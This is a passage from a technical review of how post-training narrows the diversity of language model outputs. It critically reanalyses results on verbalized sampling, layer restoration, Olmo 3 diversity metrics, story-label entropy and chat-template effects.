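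The answers themselves match the corpus much less closely. In a wider test with 40 questions of this kind, each with at least 20 correct answers, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 answers per question, 20 in each call, and counted how often each occurred. The average KL divergence from the corpus was 14.43 for direct prompting, 4.27 for a plain list and 3.50 for verbalized sampling. These figures are hard to compare with 0.12 because the questions and models differ, but the design also limits the match. If the 20 answers in each call are all different, an answer can occur at most five times in 100, even if it makes up 15% of the mentions in the corpus. The plain list covered 64% of the correct answers and verbalized sampling covered 67%, compared with 10% for direct prompting, but both flattened the distribution.

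### Results for poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing with 100 prompts for each of three tasks: continuing a poem from its first line, continuing a story, and writing a joke on a given topic. They collected 30 outputs per prompt, using six calls of five outputs each for the list and verbalized prompts, and scored diversity as the mean pairwise distance multiplied by 100. They tested nine models on poems and stories and ten on jokes, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

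The table gives averages over models. The ROUGE-L rows average the paper's per-model scores, and lower values mean less shared wording. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | Direct | List | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
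| Poems, ROUGE-L | 20.3 | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| Stories, ROUGE-L | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| Jokes, ROUGE-L | 53.5 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the improvement in the embedding scores comes from asking for several answers. The plain list accounts for 66% of the gain over direct prompting on poems, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes. Asking for probabilities adds the rest, between 3.6 and 5.1 points. That addition is fairly consistent, but on poems the plain list scored slightly higher than verbalized sampling for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. With GPT-4.1, the list did no better than direct prompting (10.6 for both), while verbalized sampling reached 15.2.

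The lexical results depend on how the model repeats itself. Under direct prompting, many models told the same joke word for word, so when verbalized sampling produced other jokes, the average ROUGE-L fell from 53.5 to 15.4. Poems rarely repeated such long stretches of text, even under direct prompting. Verbalized sampling almost doubled their embedding diversity but raised one minus ROUGE-L by only 3%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, embedding diversity on poems rose from 12.4 to 28.0, while ROUGE-L barely changed (21.6 and 21.9). A researcher who used only a lexical score on that model's poems would have concluded that the prompt had no effect.

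The human study supports the ranking of the prompts. For each task, 30 people rated 90 pairs of outputs, with both outputs in a pair from the same model and prompt. They compared the rhythm and imagery of poems, the plots of stories, and the setups and punchlines of jokes. Verbalized sampling ranked first on every task, although its lead over the plain list on jokes was only 0.08 of a point. The sample is small, with 30 pairs per prompt type in each task, and most pairs had only one rater. Agreement between raters was high for stories and jokes (0.87 and 0.86) but moderate for poems (0.54), the task that Zhang and colleagues also used for the base-model comparison. None of the rated outputs came from a base model, so the ratings do not test the two-thirds figure.

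Average quality changed little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judge, gave the poems an average of 61.9 under direct prompting and 61.0 under verbalized sampling, and the stories 59.3 and 56.5. Some losses were larger. The Llama chat model's poems fell from 48.7 to 41.5, with the same drop under the plain list. Some variants did better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the list raised both diversity (to 25.8) and quality (to 64.7) on poems.

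### The comparison with the base model

The 66.8% figure comes from the poem test on Tulu 3, whose Llama base model scored 45.4. Zhang and colleagues ran the test after each stage of post-training, and verbalized sampling scored around 30 each time.

| Stage | Direct | Verbalized | Share retained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 20.8 | about 30 | about 66% | about 37% |
| After DPO | 10.8 | 30.3 | 67% | 56% |

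Verbalized sampling closed more of the gap after DPO than before it, but its own score hardly changed. The gap had grown because direct prompting scored lower after DPO. Even then, verbalized sampling recovered just over half of the lost diversity, less than the claimed two thirds.

The results by stage also raise a problem for the theory. Direct prompting lost 34.6 points between the base model and the DPO model, and 24.6 of them (71%) were lost during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs. Raters' preference for typical text can't explain that earlier loss, at least not through the reward. Narrow fine-tuning data, which Springer and colleagues emphasize, fits it better. Verbalized sampling helped most against the later loss. It kept its score through DPO, while direct prompting lost about half of its remaining score.

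The figure also comes from only one task, one model family and one embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A rough second estimate comes from Meta's chat version of the same Llama base model, which scored 12.4 on poems with direct prompting and 28.0 with verbalized sampling. The base model scored 45.4, so verbalized sampling retained 62% of base diversity and closed 47% of the gap between direct prompting and the base model, if the two experiments used the same poems and settings. This agrees with the Tulu result, which is reassuring, but both estimates use the same task and score.

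The larger uncertainty is what the base model wrote. Zhang and colleagues report a diversity score of 45.4 for its poems but no quality score. Base models often drift off the task, and irrelevant text raises the average distance. As an invented example, suppose that the base model's real poems had an average distance of 35, that 14% of its outputs were not poems, and that every pair involving one of those had a distance of 75. The overall score would then be 0.86² × 35 + (1 − 0.86²) × 75 = 45.4, which matches the reported score. Measured against the real poems alone, verbalized sampling would retain 87% of the diversity instead of 67%. The 67% figure could also be too high if verbalized sampling gained some of its distance from worse poems, as the drop in quality for Meta's chat model suggests it might have.

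### Six lists of five

Pooling lists creates a different problem, because answers from the same call are not independent. If 30 outputs come from six calls of five, then 6 × 10 = 60 of their 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs consist of two answers from the same call. The base model's pairs are all independent.

The 60 pairs of poems from the same call have a modest direct effect on the score. If the Tulu test used six calls of five poems, like the main experiment, and poems within a call were as far apart as the base model's, at 45.4, then the 375 pairs from different calls would average 27.9 to give the overall score of 30.3. Counting only those 375 pairs would lower the share of diversity retained from 67% to 61%. Even if poems within a call had nothing in common, with a distance of 100, the remaining pairs would average 19.1, well above direct prompting's 10.8. The prompt must therefore have increased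 the differences between calls as well.

The indirect effect could be much larger, because a model can write a varied list and still repeat it on every call. In the extreme case, all six calls return the same five poems. Each poem then occurs six times and forms 15 pairs with its copies, so 75 of the 435 pairs have a distance of 0. If the other 360 pairs were as far apart on average as the base model's, the score would be 45.4 × 360/435 = 37.6. That is 83% of the base model's score and higher than the 30.3 that verbalized sampling achieved. A score of 30.3 could therefore come from 30 distinct but somewhat similar poems, from a handful of very different poems repeated across calls, or from something in between.

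Counting distinct answers would separate these cases, giving five for the repeated list and up to 30 for the varied set. Another solution is to make 30 calls and keep one answer from each, chosen according to the stated probabilities. The answers would then be independent, like the base model's, and the experiment would match the theory. This would require five times as many calls, which a user who only wants some varied jokes has no reason to make, but it is a fairer test of the claim that prompting restores the base model's distribution.

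### Tests by other researchers

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) combines verbalized sampling with a change to the model itself, called selective layer restoration. Post-training changes the weights in a language model's stack of layers. This method puts the base model's weights back into one continuous block of those layers and leaves the rest of the chat model unchanged. To choose the block, Zhang, Wang and Soh asked each hybrid model for random digits and letters within a given range. They picked the hybrid with the most evenly distributed answers among those that kept at least 90% of the chat model's score for valid replies. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they restored six layers, 12 to 17.

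The hybrids were tested on the 40 open-ended questions from the verbalized sampling study, with 128 answers per question. For verbalized sampling, these came from 32 calls that each produced four answers. The table shows the effective number of correct answers, calculated from the average entropy. The figure in brackets is the percentage of all correct answers that appeared at least once.

| Model | Chat, direct | Chat, verbalized | Hybrid, direct | Hybrid, verbalized |
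|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2 (20%) | 7.4 (37%) | 10.2 (46%) | 14.8 (64%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9 (9%) | 5.9 (25%) | 4.9 (23%) | 7.2 (32%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 (10%) | 5.2 (19%) | 6.2 (31%) | 7.8 (36%) |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity in all three chat models, which confirms the main finding with different researchers, smaller models and a measure that counts answers instead of measuring distances. But with four different answers per call, a model that repeated one correct list 32 times would have an effective number of 4. Gemma's 5.2 and Qwen's 5.9 are not far above that. Much of their improvement over direct prompting may therefore come from giving four answers in each reply, even if the list changes little between calls.

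Under the same verbalized prompt, every hybrid produced more variety than the chat model it came from, with a small loss of precision (from 95.4% to 92.4% correct for Llama, and a smaller drop for the other two). The prompt alone therefore did not recover all the available variety. This suggests that part of the collapse lies in the weights, although a better prompt might reach the same answers. Zhang, Wang and Soh did not report scores for the base models, so we cannot tell how close either method comes to full recovery. All three models also have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

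*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open chat models as part of a study on choosing the best model for each request. The study collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests, using prompts that asked for one answer per call, two answers, or all the answers the model could think of, without mentioning probabilities. With a model chosen at random for each request, the average number of distinct answers was 13.7 with one per call, 18.3 with two and 27.8 with the open-ended list. Asking for a plain list therefore roughly doubled the count, which is consistent with its large share of the gains on poems, stories and jokes.

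The longer lists also lowered average quality, from 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 10 with one answer per call to 3.7 with the open-ended list, and quality declined further the longer a list went on. On another set of requests, the answers became about two thirds shorter. The five-item lists in the verbalized sampling study probably avoid much of this decline. Zhang and colleagues kept them short because they had seen quality drop when they asked for too many answers at once. Their figure of two thirds of base diversity should not be applied to a prompt that asks for 50 answers.

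The two-thirds figure also should not be applied to newer models without a test. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, which would suggest bigger benefits for 2026 models, but they compared only two pairs of models, on poems, and with the standard prompt only one pair fits the finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 6.4. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the open-ended list on newer commercial models. GPT-5.4 gave 27.0 distinct answers out of 50, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 23.7, so about half of each model's answers repeated an earlier one, even though the prompt asked for as many distinct answers as possible. The most varied open model, the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, gave 42.6, but its answers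 averaged 3.0 for quality, compared with 4.4 to 5.0 for the three commercial models.

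## Olmo 3: vocabulary becomes more varied while content narrows

The two-thirds figure for verbalized sampling comes from a single embedding score. Karouzos and colleagues applied four measures to the same outputs from the Olmo 3 models and found that diversity rose by some measures and fell by others. On story prompts, one chat model's lexical diversity was more than three times the base model's, while its embedding diversity was less than half.

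### Thirteen models from one base

All 13 models have 7 billion parameters, and 12 of them descend from the same base model along three training lines:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, again followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
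- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks cover summarization, mathematics, factual questions, programming, instruction following, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

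The table compares the base model with the final Think model. EAD here is an average over sequences of one to five tokens. Embedding diversity is the mean pairwise distance between embeddings. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. On the study's NLI scale, pairs that entail each other score near 0 and neutral pairs score near 1.

| Task | EAD | Embedding diversity | Vendi score | NLI diversity |
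|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 6.9 → 2.6 | 1.16 → 1.12 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 4.6 → 1.6 | 1.09 → 1.04 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.35 → 0.16 | 4.2 → 2.2 | 0.95 → 1.03 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.09 | 5.2 → 1.6 | 1.09 → 0.89 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 | 2.1 → 1.3 | 1.08 → 0.70 |
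| Average, all tasks (NLI: without code) | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.12 | 3.4 → 1.8 | 1.03 → 0.93 |

The Think model retained 53% of the base model's diversity as measured by average Vendi score, and 36% as measured by average embedding distance. Most of this difference arises because the Vendi score has a minimum of 1. Subtracting 1 from both models' scores lowers the Vendi figure to 33%.

As in the Tulu test, most of the Think line's diversity loss came before preference training. Averaged over the tasks, the line retained 38% of the base model's embedding diversity after fine-tuning, 34% after DPO and 38% after reinforcement learning. The Instruct line retained 62%, 39% and 34% at the same stages. The RL-Zero models retained 93% but solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

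Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in the Think line to fine-tuning on the output of only two models. That is plausible, though the two lines also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. The Instruct line shows that more training could reverse the narrowing. Its fine-tuning began from the already narrow Think model and raised average embedding diversity from 0.12 to 0.19. The new examples may have restored some of the base model's range or taught the model a different one.

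### How paraphrase raises one score and lowers the other

The study attributes the split between EAD and embeddings to chat models expressing much the same content in varied wording. Small changes in wording have a large effect on word sequences. Suppose two stories contain the same 20-word sentence, except that every fifth word is different. The two versions still share 80% of their words, but they share no five-word sequence, because every run of five consecutive words includes a changed one. A chat model that sometimes writes "old" and sometimes "elderly", or "walked" and "strolled", can make most of its longer sequences new. The embeddings barely change, because the meaning barely does. Sixteen versions of one plot would therefore have a high EAD and a low embedding diversity, like the coffee joke in five wordings.

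The difference between wording and content is clearest in the news summaries. On XSum, the Think model retained 88% of the base model's EAD, which measures variety in wording, but only 20% of its embedding diversity, which measures variety in content.

For the final Think model, EAD rose on ten tasks and fell on five (XSum, GSM8K, algebra, and the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP), so Karouzos and colleagues' description of it as stable or rising is too general. The large increases were on open-ended tasks, where the base model's EAD was unusually low.

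### Repetition within the base model's outputs

Paraphrase can explain the high EAD of the Think model's stories, but not the low EAD of the base model's. Fluent prose rarely repeats a sequence of four or five words, so in 16 unrelated stories nearly all such sequences would be new, and EAD at those two lengths would be close to 1. The reported score averages five lengths, so these two alone would bring it to about 0.4. The base model scored 0.23, so its outputs almost certainly contain a lot of repeated text.

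The repetition is probably within individual stories. If the stories had repeated each other, their embeddings would have been similar, but the base model's embedding diversity was higher on stories than on any other task. Base models often fall into loops at low temperatures, and the study let each output run up to 32,768 tokens. EAD pools the 16 outputs before counting, so it does not distinguish a sentence repeated within one story from a sentence that recurs in several.

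Suppose that each of 16 stories has 140 words of new prose and then repeats its last sentence until it reaches 700 words. At most a fifth of the sequences of any length can be new. With a vocabulary of 100,000, EAD would be no higher than about 0.21, even if the stories had nothing else in common.

The study contains some indirect evidence for such loops. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at its recommended settings, including a higher temperature, its EAD on stories rose by 53%, from 0.23 to 0.36, while embedding diversity rose by only 9%. This would be expected if the new settings broke up loops without adding many new plots. The RL-Zero models, which were not fine-tuned on finished stories, also combined high embedding diversity with a low EAD of 0.29 to 0.40. But they do not report repetition within outputs or each model's output length, so the size of the effect is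 unknown.

Part of the rise in EAD from 0.23 to 0.80 therefore probably reflects less repetition in the Think model's text rather than more varied stories. EAD is also unusable as a target for diversity prompts on this task, because the Think model under direct prompting already has about 350% of the base model's lexical diversity, which leaves no gap for a prompt to close.

### The matched temperature

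Karouzos and colleagues combined the temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. The recommended settings for the base model are a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, and an appendix compares the two pairs of settings.

| Base model, average over tasks | Recommended settings | Matched settings |
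|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Vendi score | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| NLI diversity | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The matched settings lowered the base model's embedding diversity by 11% on average. The Think model retained 36% of the base model's diversity under these settings, but would have retained 32% if the base model had used its recommended settings. The appendix therefore supports the claim that temperature did not create the gap.

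However, it does not isolate the effect of temperature, because the lower top-p removes some of the unlikely tokens that the higher temperature makes more probable. On one news dataset, CNN/DailyMail, the base model was slightly more diverse at the matched settings. At a temperature of 1.0 with the wider top-p cut-off, it would probably have scored higher overall, though perhaps with more incoherent text. The appendix also tests only the base model, so it does not show how much variety the chat models would gain at a higher temperature.

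### What NLI diversity adds

The Think model's sentences did not often entail each other, so the embedding scores probably don't mean that it wrote the same story 16 times. NLI diversity on stories fell only from 1.16 to 1.12, and the Instruct model also stayed above 1, at 1.02.

Stories with the same theme and a similar plot can have low embedding diversity while their NLI diversity stays near 1. For example, if one story begins "The keeper climbed the lighthouse stairs at dusk" and another begins "Nobody had lit the lamp for nine years", an encoder would probably place them close together because they share a setting, but an NLI classifier would label them neutral, as it would two of the coffee puns.

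This suggests that the embedding drop is not a total collapse. The Think model's stories still differ in what happens from sentence to sentence, and their Vendi score of 2.6 is well above the minimum. But an NLI score near 1 is easy to reach. The classifier compares sentences by position, first with first and so on, so two versions of the same plot can also score as neutral if they present events in a different order. The measure can rule out near-copies, but it doesn't show that there are several plots.

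Low NLI scores are more informative. The Think model's score of 0.70 on GSM8K means that its solutions often entail each other, as expected of correct solutions to the same problem.

Embedding diversity could also overstate how much variety remains. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* treats both embedding and lexical scores as surface-level measures, and instead examines emotional arcs and types of opening in creative writing. The range of arcs and openings narrowed even in models whose post-training was designed to preserve diversity. Stories could differ enough in subject to get a high embedding diversity score and still all open the same way.

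### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some of the base model's variety consists of wrong answers, which few users would want back. For six tasks with answers that a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding diversity twice, once for all outputs and once for correct outputs only. The part of the loss that remains among correct answers is

share from narrowing = (D_correct,base − D_correct,chat) / (D_all,base − D_all,chat)

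The rest comes from removing errors. The table applies this formula to the study's scores for the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as format constraints.

| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Share from narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
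| GSM8K | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text puts the share of lost diversity that was variety among correct answers at 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for the mathematics tasks, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Most of these figures roughly match the table, but for MBPP the table's scores imply 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for the Think model. Removed errors account for the other 38% in the Instruct model, so the text may have reported that share by mistake. Based on the table, most of the lost diversity was variety among correct answers on five of the six tasks.

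The result on HumanEval, the apparent exception, is unreliable. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once, so its score for correct answers is based on at most 23 problems. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average accuracy of 18% for the base model, which is impossible if it solved only 14% of the problems at least once.

The scores for correct answers also cover different problems for each model because a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice. The base model's set probably contains more easy problems. If correct solutions to easy problems vary less, the formula understates the narrowing.

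For code, the study also compares the structure of correct programs, using the distance between their syntax trees. The text compares the Think model's 0.53 on HumanEval with the base model's 0.89 on MBPP, but these are different tasks. On HumanEval, the difference between the models is small (0.59 for the base model and 0.53 for Think). On MBPP it is large (0.93 and 0.59), so programs for that task did become more alike in structure as well as in embedding space.

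Varied correct solutions can be useful even when a problem has only one correct answer. In majority voting, a program samples several solutions and keeps the most common answer. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of problems on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This comparison holds single-attempt accuracy roughly constant, but the diversity may not have caused the larger gain, since the models' errors could also have differed.

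No program can separate errors from useful variety in stories. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so some of the base model's diversity may be bad writing. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's embedding diversity on stories and won only about half of their comparisons with it.

### Suppressing the reasoning and the claim about inference

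Karouzos and colleagues base their conclusion about inference on the Think models. They began the models' responses with an empty reasoning section so that the models would answer immediately. This tests whether reasoning first makes the answers more uniform.

Suppressing the reasoning apparently does not restore diversity on most tasks. Across the 12 tasks other than summarization, the final Think model's average embedding diversity was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On stories, suppressing the reasoning raised it from 0.20 to 0.25, closing 13% of the gap to the base model. The text states that suppressing the reasoning never restored diversity, but the scores for summaries contradict this. The win rates in the table show how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred a model's summary to a reference summary.

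| Task | Embedding diversity: Think | Without reasoning | Base | Gap closed | Win rate: Think | Without reasoning | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 84% | 38% | 13% | 26% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 69% | 98% | 50% | 48% |
| XSum | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 | 21% | 96% | 74% | 27% |

On TL;DR, the Think model came close to the base model's diversity, but its summaries were judged worse, so much of the new variety may consist of failed summaries. Embedding diversity rose sharply, while EAD, which measures lexical diversity, fell from 0.78 to 0.56.

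Karouzos and colleagues did not try a diversity prompt or raise the chat models' temperature, though they cite earlier work that found temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training. Their list of possible remedies includes conformative decoding, which is applied at inference.

A collapse located in the weights may still be treatable at inference, because the same weights can produce a narrow range of answers to "Write a story" and a wider one to "Write five different stories". The layer-restoration experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a prompt can recover some of the lost variety, even if recovering the rest requires changing the model. For Olmo 3, the evidence supports only the claim that switching off the reasoning is not a general remedy.

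## Stories: what varies when a chat model is asked to brainstorm

Karouzos and colleagues did not try any prompt meant to make the Olmo chat models' stories as varied as the base model's, but Springer and colleagues tested such prompts on other models. They gave each story labels that a reader could check, such as the main character's name and the setting, and calculated how evenly the stories were spread over the labels instead of measuring distances between embeddings.

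### Entropy over one-word labels

The experiment covers four sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and four of Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), each as a base model and as the developer's chat model. Every model writes stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then labels eight attributes of each story with one word each: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, worldbuilding and imagery. The score is the semantic entropy of each attribute's labels, averaged over the eight attributes.

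The following invented stories, cut to their first sentences, show what it ignores:

1. Once upon a time, a girl named Lily left her quiet village to see the sea.
2. Once upon a time, nobody in the village could explain why Lily's lantern sang.
3. Once upon a time, young Lily mended every clock in our village.
4. Once upon a time, a village well ran dry, and only Tom dared climb down.

After the shared opening, no pair of adjacent words occurs twice, so distinct-2 for the rest of the text is 1.00. Suppose that the judge labels three of the attributes as in the table, where entropy is in bits (logarithms to base 2):

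| Attribute | Labels for stories 1 to 4 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Main character | Lily, Lily, Lily, Tom | 0.81 |
| Location | village, village, village, village | 0 |
| Genre | adventure, fantasy, realism, adventure | 1.50 |

The average is 0.77 bits, which corresponds to 1.7 equally common labels per attribute. Four stories with different labels throughout would score 2 bits.

Because the score treats each attribute separately, it misses attributes that tend to appear together. If a model sets half its stories in a lighthouse with Elias and half in a forest with Mara, name and location each have an entropy of 1 bit. Both entropies would be the same if the model mixed the two names and two places freely, even though it would then produce four combinations instead of two.

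### Direct, brainstorm and list prompts

The chat models received direct, brainstorm-first and list prompts. The list prompt asked for 2, 8 or 32 diverse stories. Springer and colleagues pooled the stories from all calls before calculating entropy.

The alternative prompts raised entropy, especially the list prompt, but did not close the gap to the base models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger chat models mostly wrote less varied ones. The benchmark NoveltyBench had already found this decline in chat models with direct prompting. The one exception was Llama with the list prompt, where the chat models' entropy stayed roughly constant as they grew, but the gap still widened because the base models' entropy rose.

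Springer and colleagues only plot these results, but they list the values for three smaller models that they pretrained themselves and then fine-tuned on the Tulu 3 examples. The last two columns below compare each fine-tuned model with its base, first by entropy and then by effective number, assuming the scores are in bits like the paper's other entropies.

| Model size | Base | Fine-tuned | Share retained, entropy | Share retained, effective number |
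|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 83% | 38% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 78% | 28% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 80% | 31% |

Entropy is a logarithm, so a small drop in entropy can mean a large loss of variety. The largest model's average fell by 1.68 bits, which reduces the effective number of labels per attribute from about 377 to 118. The true loss may be larger, because entropy calculated from a sample is too low when many labels are rare, and this affects the more varied base model most.

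The effect of size is also less clear in these models than in the released ones. As size increases, the fine-tuned models' entropy falls and then rises, and the gap is widest at 1 billion parameters.

Springer and colleagues attribute the trend in the released models to how closely a model fits its fine-tuning data. In their own experiments, models that predicted the fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, and so did models fine-tuned on more examples. They also fine-tuned a model on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the range of topics in its output narrowed with the range in the data. Their remedy adds tags for topic, setting and similar features to the pretraining text, and prevents fine-tuning from changing how the model predicts those tags. It closes about 85% of the gap in the 2.5-billion-parameter model.

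### The choice of labels and judge

All eight attributes have equal weight in the average score, so a prompt that makes only the characters' names more varied can raise it noticeably. If the entropy of names rises from 4 bits to 8 and nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.5 bits, which would be 30% of the gap in the 2.5-billion-parameter model.

Names can change without the plot changing. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and calculated the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name. It averaged 7.3% under ordinary prompts. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most frequent names almost eliminated repetition of those names, but other names became common instead, such as Hemlock, which one Gemma model used 44 times.

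A two-step method worked much better. The model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, a form of verbalized sampling. Choosing a set according to these probabilities reduced shared names by 89% on average. The model wrote the story before it chose the names, so the choice could not have affected the plot, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues caution that their results do not establish more varied plots. Diversity measured by the main-character label would still show a large increase.

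The size of the difference between models also depends on the judge. Springer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score stories from two versions of the 2.5-billion-parameter model, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with their remedy. At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-5.4 scored them 7.39 and 8.10, while the Qwen judge scored them 6.88 and 8.30. Both judges scored the version with the remedy higher, but the difference was half as large with GPT-5.4 (0.71 instead of 1.42). GPT-5.4 did not score the base model, so this check does not show how much the gap to the base model depends on the judge.

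GPT-5.4's scores also changed oddly as temperature increased. For the ordinary fine-tuned model, they rose from 5.07 at a temperature of 0.6 to 7.39 at 1.0, then fell to 6.41 at 1.1. They may have fallen because many stories became incoherent and received the same few labels. Incoherent stories could lower a base model's score in the same way, while stories that drift off the task could raise it by adding new genre and location labels.

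### Separating the chat template from the weights

The base models continued a text that began "Once upon a time", while the chat models were told to begin with that phrase. Chat models normally receive instructions inside a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. The two groups therefore differ in both their weights and the format of their prompts.

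In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompt format and kept the weights fixed. They gave five chat models of at most 8 billion parameters the same instructions, both with the full template and as bare text. For each of three story datasets, they used 512 prompts with ten responses each, and measured diversity as the mean pairwise distance between response embeddings. The table averages their scores over the five models.

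| Story dataset | Full template | Bare instruction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts | 0.378 | 0.481 | 27% |
| ROCStory | 0.246 | 0.431 | 75% |
| Story Cloze | 0.245 | 0.403 | 65% |

The bare instruction scored higher for every model on all three datasets, and in 26 of the 30 comparisons on other tasks, such as answering questions and recommending books. Keeping only the plain words "user" and "assistant" gave lower diversity than removing all formatting, so the special markers are not the only cause.

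Asking for creativity inside the template helped much less than using the bare instruction. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the request raised the WritingPrompts score from 0.329 to 0.343, while the bare instruction reached 0.477. The request therefore closed 9% of the gap between the two formats on WritingPrompts, 16% on ROCStory and 18% on Story Cloze. On book recommendations, it reduced diversity to less than half its level under the ordinary template.

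The bare instruction may work because it differs from the format used in fine-tuning, rather than because it lacks a template. Yun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning another Llama model without chat formatting and giving it bare instructions. They describe its diversity as on par with that of a template-trained model given bare instructions. That is roughly true on WritingPrompts (0.526 and 0.551). On ROCStory and Story Cloze, however, the new model scored 0.398 and 0.391, much closer to the template-trained model's scores with its template (0.365 and 0.377) than without it (0.474 and 0.456). On those two datasets, most of the diversity gained by dropping the template seems to have come from the mismatch with training.

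Removing the template also lowered answer quality on general requests. When a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the template gave better results than the bare instruction at every sample size. The diversity tests did not include a base model, so they do not show how much the bare instruction narrows the diversity gap between chat and base models.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families under three conditions: the base model with a text to complete, the chat model with the same text, and the chat model with a request in its chat template. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the weights, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the format.

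To keep the base models writing stories, Peeperkorn and colleagues added the first 20 tokens of a human-written story for the same prompt. They used 53 prompts with 50 different openings each, and every condition received the same openings.

With the completion prompt, the chat models' stories were less diverse than the base models' in all five families (p < .001). This held for Vendi scores based on word sequences or embeddings, and for a measure based on the spread of the embeddings. The chat template reduced diversity further (p < .01), except in the word-sequence score for Llama 3.1 8B. Both the weights and the format therefore contribute to the gap, but the significance tests do not measure how much each contributes.

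The 50 openings add some variety of their own, which probably narrows the measured gap. Even a chat model that keeps producing the same plot has to start it in 50 different ways. Springer and colleagues' single fairy-tale opening adds no such variety, but it limits the kinds of story that either model is likely to write. The gap appears in both experiments, so the choice of opening is unlikely to have created it.

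Completion prompts also raise diversity without restoring it to the base model's level. This extends Springer and colleagues' negative result beyond brainstorming and lists, though only for small models. None of these experiments combined a completion prompt with a list or a brainstorm, which might recover more diversity than either does alone.

### Repeated plots

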